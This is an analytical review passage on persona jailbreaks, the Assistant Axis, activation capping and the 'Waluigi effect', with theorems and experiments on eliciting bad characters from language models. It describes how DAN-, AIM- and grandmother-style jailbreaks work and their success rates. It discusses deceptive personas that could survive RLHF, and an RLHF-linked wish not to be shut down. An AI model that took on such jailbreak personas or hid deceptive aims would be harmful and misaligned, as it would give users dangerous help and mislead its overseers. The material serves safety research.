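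Measurements inside trained models give a more direct test. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for an internal direction that separates the assistant from other characters. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, for 1,200 replies per role. They discarded replies that didn't express the role well enough and averaged the model's internal states over the rest.

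They then searched for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and analyst. The models' ordinary assistant persona lay almost at the analyst end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average state during ordinary assistant replies minus the average for fully role-played characters.

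The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues passed the same replies through Gemma's base model, they found nearly identical main directions. Pushing two base models towards the assistant end made them more likely to continue a sentence about their job with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant. Later training therefore appears to have built the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, as the simulator account predicts.

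Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much rarer. The models mostly still engaged with the question but turned to something harmless, so the axis can't simply be the refusal direction.

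In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its position on the axis started far from the assistant end and moved further away when they asked about the broker's background. Ordinary requests for explanations moved it back toward the assistant end. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but after this shift it refused a question about getting a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

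In a larger experiment, the model played one of the 275 roles in its first reply and then received a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant persona makes harmful answers possible, but whether the model gives them depends a lot on the new character.

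Another result complicates the idea that evidence builds up over a conversation. In long simulated chats, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. But each message reflects the conversation so far, so earlier text may still have an indirect effect.

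To hold a model near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it replaces the internal state h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis as a vector of length one, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds back exactly the shortfall. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

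Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, leaving a little over 40% of them. It caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these tests, which may make the figures look somewhat better than they should. Still, the experiment shows that a model's position on the axis is part of why these jailbreaks work. All three models are much less capable than the best current models, and none used written reasoning.

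### Refusal and persona together

If a persona jailbreak both weakens refusal and installs a character, correcting the two effects separately may help. Bosco and Srinivasan tried this in September 2026, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, on a small open model called Falcon-Mamba-7B. It is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running memory, whereas most language models retrieve information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

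Bosco and Srinivasan computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a persona direction from how a DAN-style role play changed the model's internal state on harmful prompts. They then strengthened the refusal direction, suppressed the persona direction, or did both. The percentages show how often harmful requests inside the role play got a reply that another model, Llama Guard 3, classified as unsafe.

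| Change to Falcon-Mamba-7B (Bosco and Srinivasan) | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38.0% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona alone had almost no effect, but it removed another 20.5 points once refusal was strengthened. The replies in a related test suggest why. When only refusal was strengthened, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but some still went on to give a harmful answer. Bosco and Srinivasan think the model keeps returning to the character as it writes because the role play is still in the text. A simulator would do this, because a short disclaimer is weak evidence against a long prompt.

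The result doesn't carry over reliably to other models. On Mistral-7B, which uses attention, the combined change reduced unsafe replies to the role play only from 86.0% to 51.0%. It worked much better on the same model against a stronger persona attack based on AIM. In a single run, strengthening refusal alone lowered that attack's success rate from 97.0% to 77.0%, and adding persona suppression lowered it to 5.0%. The combination failed in different ways on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, which have other designs. Refusal and persona are therefore separable in at least some models, but Bosco and Srinivasan had to calibrate the correction for each one.

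## The Waluigi effect

On the simulator account, the right prompt can call up almost any character the model has learned from its training text. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* makes the narrower claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the opposite property out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's games, in which Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of the friendly Luigi. In Nardo's terms, a luigi is the character a developer wants, and a waluigi is its opposite, which may be posing as the luigi.

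Nardo claims that training a chatbot to be polite makes it easier for a user to make it rude. This is stronger than the claim that a prompt can elicit any character, which implies only that a user can still make a polite chatbot rude. A jailbreak of a finished chatbot supports only the weaker claim, because it doesn't show whether the chatbot was harder to make rude before that training.

### Rules, signs and villains

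Nardo's example is a chatbot that is supposed to hate croissants. The developer writes a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and loves bacon and eggs. Bob agrees and mocks France, and the model then continues the dialogue as Bob. Nardo gives three reasons to expect that Bob will turn out to love croissants, and regards them as the same explanation put three ways.

One reason is that rules tend to appear in places where people break them. Someone who opened a novel at this dialogue might guess that Bob lives under a regime that dictates what people eat for breakfast, and that he secretly loves croissants. Outside fiction, a forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had people talking about them. A model that has learned this pattern will assign some probability to the possibility that Bob is only pretending.

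Another reason is that a trait takes much more information to describe than to reverse. Describing a patriotic Englishman with strong views on French pastry takes a lot of information, but once the model has that character, turning his hatred of croissants into love takes little more. Nardo measures the information in bits, as −log₂ of a character's probability. Suppose the luigi takes 20 bits to find (about one chance in a million) and the reversal takes three (one in eight). The developer has already supplied the first 20 bits, so a user who wants the waluigi has to supply only three.

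The third reason is that stories pair heroes with their opposites. In *101 Dalmatians*, a couple who love dogs and want a family meet Cruella de Vil, who wants the dogs for their fur. Likewise, a story in which Bob hates croissants is more likely to include a rival who loves them.

These arguments apply better to prompts than to training. A rule in a prompt can serve as a sign of trouble ahead, whereas RLHF adds no rule to the text and supplies many examples of an assistant who keeps the rules. The argument from signs also covers only the work of describing the waluigi, but the user must also overcome training that makes bad replies less probable. For a common trait, describing the polite character first may reduce that work only slightly, since a base model can represent rudeness without first learning to be polite. Many characters also have no single opposite, as a preacher's could be an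 atheist or a rival preacher.

Nardo reads DAN as ChatGPT's waluigi, and the description fits, since DAN is much like ChatGPT with its attitude to rules reversed. But a long prompt that spells out a rebellious character should also work if only the weaker claim is true. If training had left DAN only a few bits away, one might expect a shorter prompt to be enough. The grandmother prompt is harder to explain this way, since nothing in its story reverses the assistant's character.

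### Do conversations collapse into waluigis?

Nardo also conjectures that waluigis are attractor states, so a long enough conversation will end up in one, because a waluigi can pretend to be a luigi but a luigi never behaves like a waluigi. One declaration of love for croissants therefore rules out the luigi for good, but the waluigi remains possible after any number of declarations of hatred for them.

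An example from the comments on the post shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the luigi always says A, the waluigi says A or B equally often, and each is equally likely to be speaking at the start. The luigi is twice as likely to say A, so by Bayes' rule each A halves the odds that the waluigi is speaking. After ten As, those odds are 1 to 1,024, a probability of 1/1,025. Further As make the waluigi less likely but never rule it out. If the model's context holds all the earlier text, the chance that B ever appears is one half, the same as the chance that the waluigi was speaking at the start.

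The conjecture is more plausible if the model has a short memory. If its memory covers only the last ten steps, an unbroken run of As can't lower the probability of the waluigi below 1/1,025. The chance of a B at each step then stays at 1/2,050, and over enough steps a B is practically certain. How long that takes depends heavily on the length of the memory.

| Steps remembered | Lowest probability of the waluigi | Average wait for B once memory is full of As |
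|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/33 | 66 steps |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 2,050 steps |
| 20 | 1/1,048,577 | about 2.1 million steps |

Each extra step of memory roughly doubles the wait, and current chatbots can take in far more than 20 lines of conversation. A short memory also makes the collapse reversible. After a B, the model behaves as the waluigi until ten As in a row push the last B out of its memory, which takes 2,046 steps on average. In the long run, a model with a ten-step memory spends about half its time in each state. Nardo conceded in the comments that collapse is not inevitable.

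The example depends on the waluigi saying B half the time. A more careful waluigi would lose probability more slowly with each A, but it would also say B less often.

Nardo's evidence for the conjecture is a set of published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never turned polite again. This sample is biased, because users had more reason to publish conversations that went wrong and stayed wrong. Lu and colleagues' experiment also contains a counterexample, in which Qwen was playing a criminal information broker and moved back towards the assistant persona after some ordinary requests.

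### Hidden waluigis and RLHF

RLHF may fail to remove waluigis if they can pass for luigis. Nardo argues that a deceptive croissant lover will give raters who hate croissants the answers they want, so RLHF selects for the waluigi along with the luigi.

One objection in the comments was that RLHF needs some causal path to strengthen a hidden waluigi. Training changes the network based on its replies and their scores, so it would not reinforce a character that has no influence on the replies. The post's argument implies that the waluigi does have an influence, because it helps produce the approved replies.

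Whether that makes the waluigi stronger depends on whether it is compared with its own earlier probability or with the luigi. Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model gives the luigi a probability of 10%, a perfectly disguised waluigi 1%, and characters who openly misbehave the other 89%. If training removes only the openly misbehaving characters, the luigi rises to about 91% and the waluigi to about 9%. The waluigi is now nine times as likely as before, but its odds against the luigi are still 1:10. This is probably the best case for Nardo's claim, and it requires a waluigi that never misbehaves during training. One that says B half the time would lose reward and become rarer. The base model would also have been far easier to provoke into bad behaviour, since openly misbehaving characters made up 89% of the probability.

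Nardo also cites experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some worrying behaviours, such as expressing a wish not to be shut down, tended to increase with RLHF. These results are evidence that RLHF can have bad side effects, but they are weaker evidence for hidden waluigis, because we would expect a hidden waluigi to conceal such a wish.

### How much prompting does it take?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of a mixture of characters into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as

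P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the share of the bad one before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the bad component stays bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The second is that the components remain distinguishable: in text written by the bad component, each new sentence must supply, on average, more than some fixed amount of evidence, d, that the bad component wrote it. (The evidence is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the sentence is under P₋ than under P₊.) Then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

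(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

Some prompt works for any nonzero α, however small. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/d sentences, or about 1.4 if d is 5.

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture itself assumes little. The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that one part stays bad and distinguishable from the other under every prompt, and nobody has extracted such parts from a real model. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes, so an attack would still count as successful if the model started badly and then recovered.

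Wolf and colleagues experimented on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to show an undesired behaviour, as a stand-in for the original's bad component, then fed text from the copy to the original. From the first few sentences they estimated that ln(1/α)/d was about 3, close to the number of sentences that actually turned the model's behaviour bad. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

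They also analysed conversations, where the attacker needs more text in total because each well-behaved reply from the model counts as evidence for the good component, which Nardo calls the luigi.

This supports the weaker claim that a prompt can elicit whatever training has left possible. For Nardo's claim to hold in this framework, training would have to shorten the prompt needed, which it could do if it raised d by a larger factor than it raised ln(1/α). Wolf and colleagues found a preliminary sign that d rises: their estimate was about five times larger for the RLHF model than for the pretrained model on both behaviours they tested. They suggest that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, and leave this as an open conjecture.

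In an invented example, ln(1/α) and d are both 4 in the base model, so a prompt of about one sentence is enough to elicit the opposite behavior, ignoring the other terms. If training raises both fivefold, to 20, the bad component falls from one chance in 55 to one in 485 million, but one sentence is still enough. Training has therefore made the opposite neither easier nor harder to elicit. Wolf and colleagues also report that pretrained models, which nobody has trained to behave well, take little effort to provoke, so there is little room for training to make provocation easier.

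### A theorem about compensating weights

The most direct attempt to prove the Waluigi effect comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They also treat the model as a combination of components, but they multiply the probabilities where Wolf's group adds them:

P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … / Z

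Here o is an outcome, such as the next token. The weights w add up to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each component has a profile v, which is the logarithm of its probability for each outcome minus the average of that logarithm under P. The agreement between two components, ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, is the average under P of the product of their profiles. It is positive if the components tend to favour the same outcomes and negative if one tends to favour outcomes that the other disfavours.

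Now increase the luigi's weight by δ while keeping the model's overall behaviour within a small distance ε of where it was. For small changes, Lee and colleagues show that

sum over i of Δwᵢ × ⟨vᵢ, v_luigi⟩ ≤ (ε + error) × ‖v_luigi‖

where Δwᵢ is the change in a component's weight and ‖v_luigi‖ is the size of the luigi's profile. The luigi's own term is δ × ‖v_luigi‖², which is positive. If that is larger than the right-hand side, something else has to pull the sum back down. A component that opposes the luigi can gain weight, or one that agrees with it can lose weight.

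In both rows below, the luigi gains 0.1, the weight changes add up to zero, and the push in the luigi's direction cancels out. The numbers are invented.

| | Luigi | Second luigi-like component | Neutral component | Waluigi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with luigi | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Waluigi compensates | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Luigi-like component compensates | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The waluigi can gain weight only if another component loses enough for both it and the luigi. In the last row the waluigi gains none, because one good character replaces another. The general theorem allows this case.

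Lee and colleagues then state a special case in which the waluigi must gain weight. It assumes that the waluigi is the only component opposed to the luigi and that no other component loses weight. But the weight changes must add up to zero, so if the luigi gains weight, the waluigi must lose at least as much. Both changes push behaviour in the luigi's direction, which violates the condition that behaviour stays nearly fixed. No update can satisfy all the premises, so the special case never applies. This contradiction doesn't appear in the proof because the proof never uses the requirement that the changes add up to zero.

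It is also doubtful that safety training keeps behaviour nearly fixed, as the theorem requires. A KL penalty limits how far the model drifts, but developers train a model to refuse because they want its behaviour to change, often by a lot. Once the permitted change is as large as the shift the luigi would cause by itself, the theorem no longer implies any compensation.

Lee and colleagues prove that bringing out a waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the luigi alone, for the same small change in overall behaviour. This works when the waluigi adds a direction of adjustment that the existing components lacked and that is relevant to the bad outcomes. They did not test this on a model, and they describe "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for parts of the mathematics, which need not match any persona inside a real network.

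### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly bad, produce something closer to a real waluigi. The standard example is the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss. Its result is roughly what one would expect if many good traits were linked so that training could reverse them together. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes later studies that linked such changes to coherent internal directions, some of which resemble personas.

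Su and colleagues fine-tuned two open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Another model had written the answers in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. Training on the evil answers made the models much more malicious than training on merely incorrect advice did, and barely lowered their scores on a general knowledge test.

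They then tried persona jailbreaks suited to each character on 100 harmful requests, using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the response contained usable harmful instructions.

| Jailbreak success before → after fine-tuning (Su and colleagues) | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% → 76% | 0% → 56% | 0% → 72% |
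| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% → 81% | 0% → 45% | 0% → 81% |

A model that has learned a bad character is clearly easier to jailbreak with a prompt that matches that character. But the hallucinating assistant got past refusals about as well as the evil one, even though it is more the opposite of honest than of harmless. So a character can get past a refusal without being the opposite of the trait that caused the refusal.

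Su and colleagues also measured an internal direction for "evil" in Qwen. Successful persona jailbreaks moved the model's states much further along it than direct harmful requests that failed. They measured this only in models fine-tuned to be evil and models trained to turn evil when a trigger phrase appears, so it doesn't show that DAN activates an evil persona in an ordinary chatbot. They also acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. They averaged the states over the replies, and a reply full of harmful instructions might lie further along an "evil" direction than a refusal does, whatever led the model to write it.

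This study's before-and-after comparison does not test Nardo's claim, because the model was trained towards the bad character. A proper test would train a model towards a good property and measure, before and after, how much prompting it takes to bring out the opposite. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest is Wolf and colleagues' comparison of a pretrained model with its RLHF version, but the pretrained model was already easy to prompt into bad behaviour.
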